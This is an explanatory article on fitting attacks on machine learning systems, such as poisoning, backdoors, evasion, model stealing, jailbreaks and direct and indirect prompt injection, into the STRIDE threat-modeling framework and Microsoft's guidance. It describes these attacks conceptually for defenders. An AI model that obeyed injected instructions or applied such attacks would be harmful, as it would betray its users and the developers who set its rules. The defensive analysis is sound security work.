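# Extending STRIDE to machine learning models, training data and inference

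## What STRIDE is and how machine learning systems are attacked

STRIDE is an acronym for six kinds of security threat to software: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Engineers use it in threat modeling, which means working out from a system's design what could go wrong and what to do about it. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999, with operating systems, databases and office programs in mind. Since 2019, several groups have tried to fit attacks on machine learning systems into the six categories. These systems get their behavior from patterns in data instead of from rules a programmer wrote, and the groups disagree about how well the categories cover attacks on them.

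### Origin and purpose

Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, recommended that every Microsoft product team go through the six threats during the design phase. They also distinguished three terms that people often use interchangeably. A threat is any possible event, malicious or not, that would have an undesirable effect on the system's resources. A vulnerability is a feature of the system that lets the event happen, such as a missing access check. An attack is what an intruder does to exploit the vulnerability. STRIDE is a list of threats, so an analyst can use it before any code exists.

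The paper stayed inside Microsoft for more than a decade, but *20 Years of STRIDE*, a post on Adam Shostack's Shostack + Friends Blog, calls it revolutionary because it gave people a structure for finding threats themselves, while earlier papers had presented experts' conclusions. Shostack ran threat modeling at Microsoft, so he is hardly a neutral judge of Kohnfelder and Garg's work. His *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) explains that teams there used to brainstorm, which gave results that were neither complete nor repeatable, even with experts in the room. He estimated that most of the people doing the work had had at most two hours of training in the previous few years, so they needed a prompt.

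Microsoft still recommends the list in those terms. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes STRIDE as useful for novices who might otherwise overlook a whole category, and warns that it may miss design flaws that only "thinking like an attacker" will catch. (Shostack had found that this last piece of advice meant nothing to many engineers.)

Each threat violates one security property. The table follows the chart Microsoft used to teach its developers, which Shostack (2007) made public in *STRIDE chart*. Spoofing violates the property that Microsoft calls authentication and some later writers prefer to call authenticity.

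| Threat | Property it violates | Meaning | Example in ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Impersonating someone or something | A website that poses as microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code | Altering a packet as it crosses a local network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action | A user who sent an email claims not to have sent it |
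| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to people with no right to it | Putting a customer list on a public website |
| Denial of service | Availability | Cutting off or degrading service to users | Crashing a web server |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gaining capabilities without proper permission | A remote internet user runs commands on the machine |

The textbook chapter *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025) distinguishes repudiation from the other five STRIDE threats, which are ways of attacking a system. Repudiation is a way of escaping blame for something one did on the system, so it threatens the evidence needed to show later who did what.

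The categories also overlap. Someone who impersonates an administrator has committed spoofing and gained an administrator's privileges in the same step. The chapter advises analysts not to worry about this, since finding the threat under either category and fixing it fixes both. This matters for much of the argument about machine learning, because two analysts who put the same attack in different categories have not shown that STRIDE is flawed. A threat that none of the six categories would prompt anyone to look for is much stronger evidence against it.

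### From a diagram to a set of threats

Microsoft's teams at first asked what the spoofing threat was for each component of a design, then the tampering threat, and so on. According to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* (2007), this did not work well, and the teams eventually noticed that some threats apply only to some kinds of component, which led to the method called STRIDE per element.

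It starts from a data-flow diagram, a drawing of a system's processes, its data stores, the outside parties it deals with and the flows between them. The analyst then adds trust boundaries, usually as dotted lines, wherever data or control passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. The line between the public internet and a company's own network is one. A typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements, by Shostack's count. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling* (2006), set out which threats to look for at each kind of element:

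| Element | What it stands for | Threats that conventionally apply |
|---|---|---|
| External entity | People, websites and other systems outside the team's control | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Process | Running code | All six |
| Data store | Files, databases | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service; also repudiation if the store holds logs |
| Data flow | Data in motion, such as a network connection | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |

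The table omits threats that do not apply to an element. A database that only holds data runs at no privilege level, so there is nothing to elevate. An attacker can impersonate a customer, and a customer can deny having placed an order, but tampering with a customer is not a software problem. The original table by Hernan and colleagues had no entry on logs. Microsoft's 2007 account includes one because an attacker who wants to deny an action may attack the log, for instance by flooding it with entries.

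Hernan and colleagues apply STRIDE to an invented company, Fabrikam, whose salespeople send accounting files from their laptops to a central server. The flow of files crosses a trust boundary, and the row for data flows lists the threats to consider. Someone could alter the figures in transit, read them, or make the server unreachable on the last day of the quarter, when that would do the most harm. The program that collects the files is a process, so all six threats apply. For example, an impostor program could pose as the collector and gather everything the sales force sends, or a salesperson could overwrite old figures and deny it. The analyst continues until they have checked every element and the team is comfortable with the remaining threats. In one of the threats, an attacker removes a salesperson's machine from the list of approved senders. Hernan and colleagues call this tampering,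 concede that it could equally be denial of service, and tell the reader not to get hung up on the terminology.

They and Shostack both made modest claims for the method. Hernan and colleagues admit they cannot prove that parts that are each safe from spoofing remain safe when joined together. Shostack traces the table, which was not designed for trained models, to an analysis of vulnerabilities reported in real software. He says it concentrates on the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issues updates, and suggests that other organizations might extend or replace it.

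### The life of a model

*STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) divides the life of a model into stages and identifies the data that each stage produces or uses. A spam filter, for example, passes through much the same stages.

The company first collects emails as raw data. People then label each email as spam or legitimate to produce a labeled training set. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters, or weights) until the model's answers mostly agree with the labels. The resulting model is, in practice, a file of weights. The company uses a separate, smaller set of labeled emails, the validation set, to check how the model does on messages it has not learned from and to decide when to stop training. This set also deserves protection because, as Mauri and Damiani note, changing even one item in it may falsely raise the error rate and end training too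 soon.

Deployment turns the file of weights into a running service with an interface through which other programs, and often the public, can send it queries. Each query triggers an inference, in which the model takes an email and returns a verdict. The verdicts are assets too, because the mail system acts on them. Spam changes, so the company keeps checking the filter against held-out test cases and retrains it when its accuracy drops, producing a new version of the model. The new training data may well come from users who press a "report spam" button, in which case anyone with an email account can slightly influence what the filter learns next.

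In a data-flow diagram of a machine learning system, the training set and the weights are data stores, the training program and the inference service are processes, and a query is a data flow that crosses a trust boundary. Microsoft's current guidance lists machine learning models and training data among the assets that a threat model should protect, along with credit card data and medical images.

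Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through the same stages on a far larger scale, but their inference is unusual because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the software fetches all reach the model as text, often in one continuous sequence. Some of these models also work as agents, which act through tools such as email, code or a web browser.

### The attacks

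*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker has to know or control.

*Poisoning* happens during training. The attacker corrupts the training data so that the model misbehaves, sometimes on inputs in general and sometimes only on a few chosen ones. A *backdoor* is a hidden behavior, planted in training, that a chosen trigger sets off. A backdoored spam filter might work perfectly except that it lets through any message containing a particular odd phrase. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker both to plant a pattern in the training data and to present it later to the finished model.

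Other attacks target models already in service. *Evasion*, also called adversarial perturbation, alters an input so that a trained model makes a mistake, often in a way a person would not notice. Researchers have made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. *Model inversion* reconstructs training data or private features from a model's responses. *Membership inference* determines whether a given record was in the training set, which can be damaging if the training set consisted of a clinic's patients. *Model extraction*, or model stealing, copies what a model does by querying it and learning from the answers. *Resource exhaustion* makes a model use so much time, energy or money that service suffers; Vassilev and colleagues cover part of this category as energy-latency attacks. At least some versions of all five require only the ability to send queries and read the replies.

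Language models brought further attacks that work through the wording of a text. A *jailbreak* is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or told it to refuse. *Prompt injection* is text that a model treats as instructions although the writer had no authority to instruct the model. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the conversation, for example to make a shop's chatbot ignore the shop's rules. In indirect injection, the text is in a document, email or web page that the model reads for someone else. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under violations of availability, integrity and privacy, and under misuse. Prompt injection is a method of attack, and the damage depends on the injected instructions.

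### Attacks that break no rule

Several of STRIDE's definitions depend on whether an action is authorized. In Shostack's chart, information disclosure means exposing information to someone not authorized to see it, and elevation of privilege means gaining capabilities without authorization. Microsoft's current guidance defines tampering as unauthorized modification. An analyst who works from these definitions looks for an unauthorized action, but many attacks on models don't involve one.

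*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven deliberate attacks and records whether each violates the traditional technological notion of access or authorization. It classifies seven as involving no such violation, including evasion, poisoning, model inversion, membership inference and model stealing. In one of its examples, noise added to an X-ray image changes the model's reading from normal to abnormal. The attacker prepares the noise offline, then submits the image exactly as a legitimate user would.

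The count of seven depends partly on how the attacker gets in. "No" is a fair answer for poisoning when a system learns from whatever the public sends it, as Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay did. But an attacker who breaks in and edits the training database has committed tampering in Kohnfelder and Garg's original sense. STRIDE can also cover actions that break no rule. Shostack's examples of denial of service include a packet that ties up a processor for several seconds, and the sender may have been allowed to send it. However, Kohnfelder and Garg left some harm by authorized people outside the six categories. Their example was an administrator who misuses powers the system grants, a problem they thought software alone could not fully address.

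Researchers disagree about what to do with STRIDE when the attacker may have had permission for every step. Some argue that the six categories already cover attacks on models and need no change. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's supplement to its existing practice, gives machine learning a separate list of attacks. Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI keeps the six threats but redefines the security properties behind them for machine learning assets. An unrelated method from May 2026, also named STRIDE-AI, does the same. Others want to add a seventh category or use a different framework altogether.

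## The view that STRIDE needs no change

The simplest response to attacks on machine learning is to keep STRIDE as it is. Poisoning a training set is tampering, leaking patients' records through a model is information disclosure, and overloading an inference service with queries is denial of service. On this view, threat models of machine learning systems miss attacks because teams leave the training data off the diagram or don't know what an attacker can do to a model, and rewriting the categories would fix neither problem.

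Adam Shostack has publicly argued much of the case that STRIDE needs no change, though he does not accept all of it. He did so in January 2020, when he reviewed two new Microsoft documents on machine learning: a catalog of failure modes by Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, and a list of attacks by Marshall and colleagues.

### The altered X-ray

Siva Kumar and colleagues say that an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray needs no special privileges and has not misused the system in any technological sense. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020), Shostack sketches how he imagines an X-ray system works and looks for where the attacker fits in. If the file ended up on Instagram in the format hospitals use and someone altered it, the altered copy would have no effect until it was put back in the store of clinical images, which requires permission to write to that store.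 Shostack adds that the attacker has committed at least one traditional misuse, tampering.

Shostack is picturing a hospital. On a website where people upload their own scans, any user can submit an altered image, as the attacker described by Siva Kumar and colleagues would. The two sides seem to disagree mostly because they have different systems in mind. Shostack partly anticipates this when he says that the example would be clearer with a drawing of the system that marks the attackers, and with precise definitions of "misuse" and "traditional notions".

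That is a good argument for diagrams but a weaker one for STRIDE. "Tampering" is an awkward word for what happens on the upload site, because users are free to change their own files before sending them.

### Training data on the diagram

Shostack has a similar complaint about the questions that Marshall and colleagues tell reviewers to ask, such as whether the team trains its model on inputs from users. He thinks that question restates a much older one, "did you diagram?", because a data-flow diagram that includes the training data would already show where the data comes from. Their advice to change how one views trust boundaries also puzzled him, since it seemed to him to mean keeping track of all of them.

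He has a point about poisoning. Once the training set is on the diagram as a data store, the usual table lists tampering as a threat to it. If an arrow runs into it from the public internet, an analyst who has read no research on poisoning can still work out that strangers might influence what the model learns.

In *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack sketches Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that picked up abuse from Twitter. He draws three sources of training data in near-identical sketches so that the differences stand out. He doubts that his Tay sketch is accurate, because Microsoft did not retrain a full model every time somebody tweeted at Tay. He is mainly interested in the lack of any check on data quality between Twitter and the model.

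His other objection in the 2020 review is about timing. He thinks a long list of review questions suggests a security adviser who arrives just before launch, so he rewrites some of them for a team that is still designing. For example, he asks how the team will know if someone poisons its data. None of his rewritten questions requires adding a seventh category to STRIDE. He also criticizes Microsoft for saying very little about bias, but the same criticism applies to STRIDE.

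### Shostack's concession

In the same review, Shostack writes that he would not generally expect a STRIDE-centered analysis to discover perturbation attacks (evasion) "without special training for the analysts". This is hard to reconcile with his 2008 paper, where he described Microsoft's method as "usable by non-experts".

He left open what to do about it. One option was to treat the new attacks as subsets of STRIDE, an approach he was exploring in his online classes. Another was to create a new model of attacks, as Microsoft had done.

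The first option keeps the six headings and teaches machine learning examples under them. Shostack (2014) had already tried something similar in *Experimental Approaches*, where he suggested a simpler reading of an academic taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. He treated attacks that cause false negatives as attacks on integrity, and attacks that cause false positives as attacks on availability. In a spam filter, false negatives let spam through, while false positives can block so much legitimate mail that the filter's verdicts become useless. He thought the taxonomy's privacy attacks looked like a subset of information disclosure.

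The attacks fit STRIDE, but Shostack's proposal depends on training people to recognize them. Someone who has never heard that an attacker can cause false negatives on purpose will not learn it from the word "integrity".

### A pedestrian detector, element by element

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example that keeps STRIDE's six categories unchanged. The example system detects pedestrians in images, for uses such as autonomous driving. Its training labels come from pretrained models that link images to language, so people do not have to annotate the images by hand.

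The data-flow diagram has 16 elements. Two are external entities, one supplying raw images and the other pretrained models. Four are processes that extract features from the images, generate labels, train the detector and run it. The other elements are seven data flows and three data stores. Zhang and colleagues rate the likelihood of all six threats for every element, which makes 96 ratings, and use color to show how severe the impact would be.

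| Threat | What Zhang and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poisoned data or evasive images enter through the image source; a pretrained model arrives with a backdoor |
| Tampering | Someone alters the images or the pretrained models, and the errors spread to later stages |
| Repudiation | Without proper logs, someone could change the detection algorithm or its outputs undetected |
| Information disclosure | Exposed models or stored data make model stealing and membership inference possible |
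| Denial of service | Cutting off the incoming images stalls every later stage |
| Elevation of privilege | An intruder with raised access changes the algorithm's parameters or takes proprietary data |

The last two rows could describe almost any data pipeline. Zhang and colleagues single out three findings as specific to machine learning. They say poisoning differs from ordinary data corruption because corrupting as little as 5 to 10 percent of the data can significantly degrade the model. An attacker could copy the model during training by watching its training metrics and validation outputs. Once in service, the detector faces a high risk from images crafted to evade it.

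That last finding is hard to see in their own ratings. For the process that runs the detector, they rate only denial of service as highly likely, with tampering rated medium and spoofing low. The knowledge of evasion seems to have come from a data scientist, who they say identified the weaknesses specific to machine learning while a solution architect mapped the data flows. The team decided to train the detector on evasive images after the data scientist showed that a known attack worked on it. This is good evidence for Shostack's point about trained analysts, but it does not show how much the six categories contributed.

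Zhang and colleagues also depart from the conventional table of which threats apply to which kind of element. More than a third of the 96 ratings fall outside it, including two of the six "high" ones, for tampering with the image source and for spoofing the flow of incoming images. An analyst who followed the table would still have considered tampering with that flow, but would probably have pictured someone altering images in transit, whereas an evasive image is usually altered before it is sent.

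### One attack under several letters

The security company Sophos has also sorted attacks on AI systems into the unmodified STRIDE categories, in an undated article written while the first widely used list of language model risks was still in draft. It classes poisoning as tampering, and model extraction and membership inference as information disclosure, which is easy to accept. Its handling of prompt injection and repudiation is less settled. The table lists prompt injection under both spoofing and tampering, but the text connects it with spoofing and information disclosure. The only entry under repudiation is deepfakes.

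Sources differ most on how to classify evasion. Shostack's review classifies it as tampering, and Sophos as either tampering or information disclosure. Zhang and colleagues discuss it under spoofing. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, an analysis of an image classifier called Husky AI, also files it under spoofing, and the author presents this as a decision made for that threat model.

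Overlap is harmless if a category only has to bring an attack to mind, but it causes trouble if the category also has to point to a defense. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* says that each category comes with standard mitigations. The natural defense against spoofing is to authenticate the sender, and the natural defense against tampering is to protect the data from alteration. A hospital that did both would stop the attacker in Shostack's X-ray sketch. Neither would help the upload site, because the sender is who they claim to be and the file arrives unaltered.

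### A prompt or a classification

If analysts must already know about an attack to find it with STRIDE, the purpose of the categories is open to question.

Shostack says the STRIDE categories jog the memory. The chapter on the method in his 2014 book, O'Reilly's *STRIDE*, calls it a mnemonic and says that using it is "more like an elicitation technique", with the expectation that the team understands the framework. The categories depend on what the team already knows about attacks, and this is also true for ordinary software. The word "tampering" reminds people who already know that packets can be altered to ask whether it could happen on a particular connection, when they might otherwise be thinking only about passwords.

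In *Threat Model Thursday* (2020), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack discusses a catalog of 78 machine learning risks from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group. He says the catalog and STRIDE both help to answer what can go wrong, but the catalog is more like a library than "a mnemonic, checklist or prompt". A library can teach engineers about attacks they have never seen, but few people could recall 78 risks in a design meeting, so a team may well want both.

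The history supports this reply only in part, because Microsoft treated STRIDE as a classification as well as a prompt. Kohnfelder and Garg meant their list to help people find problems, as Shostack + Friends Blog points out. But Microsoft's 2007 post explaining the method calls STRIDE "a convenient classification mechanism for threats", and adds that the early teams went wrong by not treating the six items as categories for collecting threats.

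If STRIDE is a prompt, the test is whether an analyst working through the letters would think of evasion. Shostack has conceded that without special training they probably would not. STRIDE does much better with poisoning, because a reasonably careful diagram leads the analyst to it. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen tested how well 57 master's students found threats with STRIDE, but they studied the method in general, not its use on trained models.

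### Language models

An analyst who knows what to look for can also use unmodified STRIDE to find attacks on language models. AI Village's *Threat Modeling LLM Applications* applies the six categories at each trust boundary of an application built on a language model. It lists four vulnerabilities at the boundary between the model and the outside world, which includes users, websites and email. The first is prompt injection. The analysis covers both directions across this boundary, including what the model sends back to users.

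Shostack's own position has shifted. His undated post *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, is still close to the original list. He suggests extending the use of structures like STRIDE by asking how AI changes what can go wrong. He also wants teams to say whether they are training a model, operating one someone else trained, or calling one over the internet, because the threats differ. For example, a team that calls another company's model has to worry about the information it discloses in every call.

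In July 2026 he published a second list. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, writes that STRIDE "may not always respond to the unique threats from LLMs" and offers eight prompts for the parts of a system that involve a language model: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. He did not intend it to replace STRIDE, which he still applies to the whole system, and he maintains that ordinary data-flow diagrams can show language models without any extension. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026), a summary of his talk at the Black Hat security conference, complains that teams working through AI catalogs keep rediscovering threats that STRIDE already covers. He says he removed anything that standard security engineering should catch. (His firm sells threat modeling training,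 so he has an interest in people finding these lists useful.)

Most of the eight are not attacks. Hallucination, over-reliance and anthropomorphization can all do damage without an attacker. STRIDE was a list of security threats, so adding them elsewhere does not show that it failed to cover those threats. Prompt injection is harder to reconcile with the view that STRIDE needs no change, because it is an attack and Shostack thought it needed its own prompt, even though other analysts have found it with the original six categories.

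There is also an objection to his confidence in ordinary diagrams. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, argues that AI leaves STRIDE intact but breaks "the idea that systems have fixed roles". An agent may behave as a user, a service and a data pipeline at the same time, whereas STRIDE per element starts by classifying each element. This is a limited problem, because a team can draw the agent as a process, and all six threats then apply. The trust boundary is harder to draw. An agent that reads a stranger's web page and then acts with its owner's permissions combines untrusted text and trusted powers in one element, so a boundary around that element will not separate them. Bishop Fox advises treating agents as potential insider threats and using STRIDE alongside MAESTRO, a framework that models the risks layer by layer.

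## The view that machine learning attacks need their own list: Microsoft's guidance

In November 2019, two months before Shostack conceded that STRIDE alone would probably miss evasion, Microsoft published a list of attacks for its teams to check. The list supplements the Security Development Lifecycle, the security practices (including STRIDE) that Microsoft's product teams follow. Marshall and colleagues, who wrote the list, stress that those practices still matter, because breaking into the software underneath a model is easier than attacking the learning itself.

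The list's eleven attacks come from the taxonomy by Siva Kumar and colleagues. They counted more than 200 papers written in two years on how attacks make machine learning fail. Microsoft's *Finding a common language to describe AI security threats* (2019) says that inconsistent vocabulary had limited the usefulness of this research. Siva Kumar and colleagues also noticed that software developers and lawyers tended to translate each failure into a familiar attack, such as copying data out of a company. They wanted to show how the new attacks differed. Marshall and colleagues nevertheless gave all but one of the attacks on their list a "traditional parallel".

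### Questions for a design review

The first half of the guidance is for security engineers and data scientists to go through together. They start by assuming that someone has compromised both their training data and its supplier. Marshall and colleagues considered poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there were no standard ways to detect or counter it and many teams trained on unvetted public data.

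In one example from Microsoft's guidance, a company trains a model on oil futures data from a well-known, trusted website. An attacker breaks into the website and changes the figures, so the model learns from altered data even though nobody has touched the company's own systems. The example helps explain the advice to change how one views trust boundaries, which puzzled Shostack. A data-flow diagram would show that the data comes from the website, but the team might well consider the website safe. A team that assumes the website has been compromised would check the data anyway.

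The next questions are about detection and recovery. They cover how the team would know if someone had poisoned its data, whether it could trace a bad record to when it entered the dataset, and whether it could quarantine the bad data and retrain, or go back to an earlier version of the model. Another question is how the team would attack its own data sources to harm a competitor. This is a version of "thinking like an attacker", advice that Shostack had found meant nothing to many engineers, but here they have a specific target.

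Other questions concern harm to customers, such as what it would take to make the model return a result that locks legitimate users out, or what trolling would look like in this product. Marshall and colleagues count any way of subverting the product to hurt users, physically or psychologically, as a catastrophic risk.

The remaining questions deal with suppliers and with the customers and partners who have access to the model. A partner with a valid account might build an app on Microsoft's facial recognition service and use it to make deepfakes. Checking the partner's login would not prevent this, since the login is genuine. Marshall and colleagues call such access authenticated but "inappropriate", and admit that there is a gray area.

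Each group of questions ends with the names of related attacks, so a team that gives a worrying answer knows which entries to read next.

### The eleven attacks

The second half is mainly for data scientists. Most entries describe an attack, suggest defenses, name a traditional parallel and assign a severity on Microsoft's scale of critical, important, moderate and low. Marshall and colleagues divide evasion, which they call adversarial perturbation, into four variants and poisoning into two.

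| No. | Attack | Traditional parallel | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Targeted misclassification: an input that belongs to another class passes as the class the attacker wants | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| 1b | Source/target misclassification: the attacker forces a chosen label on a given input | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| 1c | Random misclassification: any wrong answer will do | Non-persistent denial of service | Important |
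| 1d | Confidence reduction: the model becomes less sure of correct answers | Non-persistent denial of service | Important |
| 2a | Targeted data poisoning | A trojaned host through which the attacker stays on the network | Critical |
| 2b | Indiscriminate data poisoning | Authenticated denial of service against a high-value asset | Important |
| 3 | Model inversion | Targeted, covert information disclosure | Important; critical for sensitive or personal data |
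| 4 | Membership inference | Data privacy | None; a privacy issue |
| 5 | Model stealing | "Unauthenticated, read-only tampering of system data, targeted high-value information disclosure?" | Important for security-sensitive models, otherwise moderate |
| 6 | Neural net reprogramming: using a model for a task its maker did not intend | None; an abuse scenario | Important to critical |
| 7 | Adversarial example in the physical domain, such as colored light on a stop sign | Elevation of privilege, remote code execution | Critical |
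| 8 | Malicious provider recovers a customer's training data | Targeted information disclosure | Important for personal data, otherwise moderate |
| 9 | Attack on the supply chain, such as a public collection of models | Compromised third-party non-security dependency; app store unknowingly hosting malware | Critical |
| 10 | Backdoor planted by an outside company that trains the model | Compromised third-party security dependency, software update mechanism or certificate authority | Critical |
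| 11 | Exploiting flaws in ordinary software that the system depends on | Compromised open source dependency; web server vulnerability | Variable, up to critical |

Marshall and colleagues don't list spoofing or repudiation as a parallel for any attack. The closest parallel to spoofing is a compromised certificate authority, which can let an attacker impersonate websites, but they use it for a dishonest company that trains models. Tampering appears only once, under model stealing, as "read-only tampering", which is close to a contradiction. Most people would describe poisoning as tampering, but its listed parallels are a trojaned host and denial of service.

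The treatment of evasion is harder to follow. Marshall and colleagues say that its end result "isn't necessarily an access violation or EOP" (elevation of privilege). They then compare the first two variants to remote elevation of privilege, explaining for the first that the attacker now controls the model. This is consistent with "necessarily", since they compare the other two variants to denial of service. But the two pairs differ roughly in whether the attacker gets a particular wrong answer or just a worse one, which has little to do with privileges. For example, a spammer who gets one message past a filter has controlled one verdict without gaining any permission.

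The parallels work better as a guide to severity. Marshall and colleagues rate every attack they compare to elevation of privilege as critical, and every attack they compare to denial of service as important. A security engineer who has never heard of adversarial perturbation knows how urgently a company treats remote elevation of privilege, and Marshall and colleagues may have meant the comparison to convey only that urgency.

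Classifying targeted misclassification as elevation of privilege doesn't show how to stop it. The usual defense against elevation of privilege is to check what each user may do, but for targeted misclassification, Marshall and colleagues suggest research methods for making a model more robust or for recognizing manipulated inputs.

Their decision to leave membership inference unrated also depends on a narrow reading of disclosure. They argue that the attacker learns whether a record was in the training set without seeing the record, so Microsoft's privacy staff should handle the attack. But if a model was trained on a clinic's patient records, being in the training set may be what a patient wanted to keep private.

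### Rating reported flaws

A threat model helps a team before release. Once a product is in use, outsiders report flaws in it, and Microsoft uses a bug bar, a table of vulnerabilities and their severities, to decide how serious each flaw is.

Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a machine learning supplement to the bug bar alongside their list of attacks. The supplement covers nine threats, all deliberate. One entry is about malicious providers, but none deals with flaws in ordinary software dependencies, which the existing bug bar could already handle. Siva Kumar and colleagues say each vulnerability in the supplement had a rating. The version now on Microsoft's site has no ratings or traditional parallels, and it refers readers to a newer classification. It keeps little of STRIDE beyond the remark that evasion need not be an elevation of privilege.

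The Microsoft Security Response Center, the team that handles vulnerability reports, introduced the newer classification in 2023. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* announced three new categories:

- Inference manipulation changes a model's response to individual requests without changing the model. It includes evasion and injected commands.
- Model manipulation interferes with training. It includes poisoning of the data and tampering with the training code or the model's design.
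- Inferential information disclosure means working out something about the training data, the model or other people's inputs from the model's behavior. It includes membership inference and model stealing.

Microsoft uses these categories alongside three of the STRIDE threats. It treats copying a model's weights from a badly configured storage account as information disclosure, editing the stored weights as tampering, and making the model respond slowly as denial of service. A stolen model can therefore fall into a new category or an old one, depending on whether the thief learned it from the model's answers or downloaded the file. This division is much clearer than the 2019 parallels, and it roughly separates attacks that use permitted queries from attacks that break an access rule. Slow responses are an exception, because an attacker may well cause them with permitted queries.

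The announcement also sets a minimum standard for a vulnerability. The reporter must show a clear change to a valid input that consistently produces wrong outputs and has a demonstrable effect on security, so finding an image that the model gets wrong is not enough.

Microsoft has since revised the classification, and the current version rates several attacks very differently from the 2019 list:

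| Attack | 2019 list | Current classification |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Critical or important, depending on the variant | Critical or important if it exposes another user's data or performs privileged actions for them; otherwise a content-related issue |
| Poisoning | Critical if targeted, important if indiscriminate | Critical if the model makes decisions about other users or produces content for them; low if it affects only the attacker |
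| Reconstructing training data | Important, or critical for sensitive data | Important, moderate or low, depending on how confidential the data is |
| Membership inference | Unrated | Moderate for confidential data, otherwise low |
| Model stealing | Important or moderate | Critical for a confidential model, important for one in general use within the company's data scheme, low for a public one |

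The 2019 ratings mostly follow the type of attack, while the current ones depend on who is harmed and how confidential the information was. This greatly changes how evasion is rated. The 2019 guidance gave getting a malicious email past a filter as an example of a critical attack. The 2023 announcement would have rated it by its effect on other users. Under the current wording, it would apparently be a content-related issue, which Microsoft assesses separately under its responsible AI principles, unless it also exposed someone's data or triggered a privileged action. The same test applies to prompt injection, which has replaced the broader "command injection" of 2023.

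Microsoft reserves the right to change the classification at any time. In January 2020, Shostack suggested on the Shostack + Friends Blog that models like these be given names and version numbers so that people could discuss them more precisely. This seems like good advice because, after the revisions since then, "Microsoft's bug bar" can mean quite different things.

### Starting from assets

In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an expanded Security Development Lifecycle for AI and promised guidance on threat modeling. Microsoft claims that traditional threat models fail to account for prompt injection, data poisoning and malicious interactions with tools, but gives no example of one that did. Analysts using unmodified STRIDE have found both data poisoning and prompt injection.

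In the guidance's example of poisoning, an attacker trains a login system to accept a picture of a raccoon wearing a monocle, and the picture then works as a skeleton key.

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a blog post from the same month, tells teams to "start with assets, not attacks", whereas a list like the one from 2019 starts with attacks. The assets include users' safety, their trust in the system, and the integrity of its instructions and of an agent's actions. The team then works out how the system actually assembles its prompts, which outside data it reads, which tools it can use and when a person must approve an action. After that, it considers how someone might misuse the system, accidentally or deliberately.

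Microsoft also tells teams to rank threats by impact and use likelihood to choose the response. Frequent failures need automatic controls, while a person may handle rare ones. The usual method multiplies impact by likelihood, so a severe but rare failure can end up near the bottom of the list, even though a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may still happen thousands of times a day in a service with a global audience.

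The post does not mention STRIDE by name, but it covers some of the same concerns, such as privilege escalation and data theft, and uses the idea of a trust boundary. It treats the process that assembles a prompt as a security boundary, and it considers every point where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions high-risk by default.

*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), which is not from Microsoft, makes a similar argument. It criticizes frameworks that analyze individual attacks on specific products and proposes tracing how conventional and AI-specific vulnerabilities affect each important asset.

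A team that starts with assets still needs to know about attacks. It may decide that the integrity of an agent's instructions matters but not know how a stranger could interfere with them. *Complete AI threat modeling*, a page of recommended practices from Microsoft's company-wide security program, the Secure Future Initiative, repeats the advice on assets and recommends that teams document data flows and trust boundaries. It never mentions STRIDE. For agents that use tools, it links to a catalog of threats from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance.

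For generative AI applications that handle sensitive data, it links to the 2019 list and advises treating outside input as untrusted and isolating it from the system's instructions. This advice is meant to prevent prompt injection, but the 2019 list still has no entry for that attack, even though Marshall and colleagues called their guidance a living document.

### The case for a list

The best argument for a separate list is that security engineers and data scientists rarely have the same skills. Marshall and colleagues wanted the two groups to be able to discuss threats in a structured way without learning each other's fields.

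Suppose a security engineer reviewing a spam filter uses a question from the list and asks whether the model returns raw confidence scores. The data scientist says it does, to several decimal places. According to the entry on model stealing, an attacker can use exact probabilities to solve for the unknown values inside a model. The entry recommends rounding them, since most honest users don't need the precision. With the list, the engineer could raise the problem without knowing the mathematics or relying on the data scientist to think of it. STRIDE's "information disclosure" category alone would have been much less likely to prompt that conversation.

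In the session *AI Security Engineering*, Marshall, Parikh and Rojas gave each profession its own problem: security engineers have to protect a service, data scientists have to detect attacks on it, and first responders have to decide which reports are urgent. Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) similarly directs developers to the threat modeling guidance and incident responders to the bug bar.

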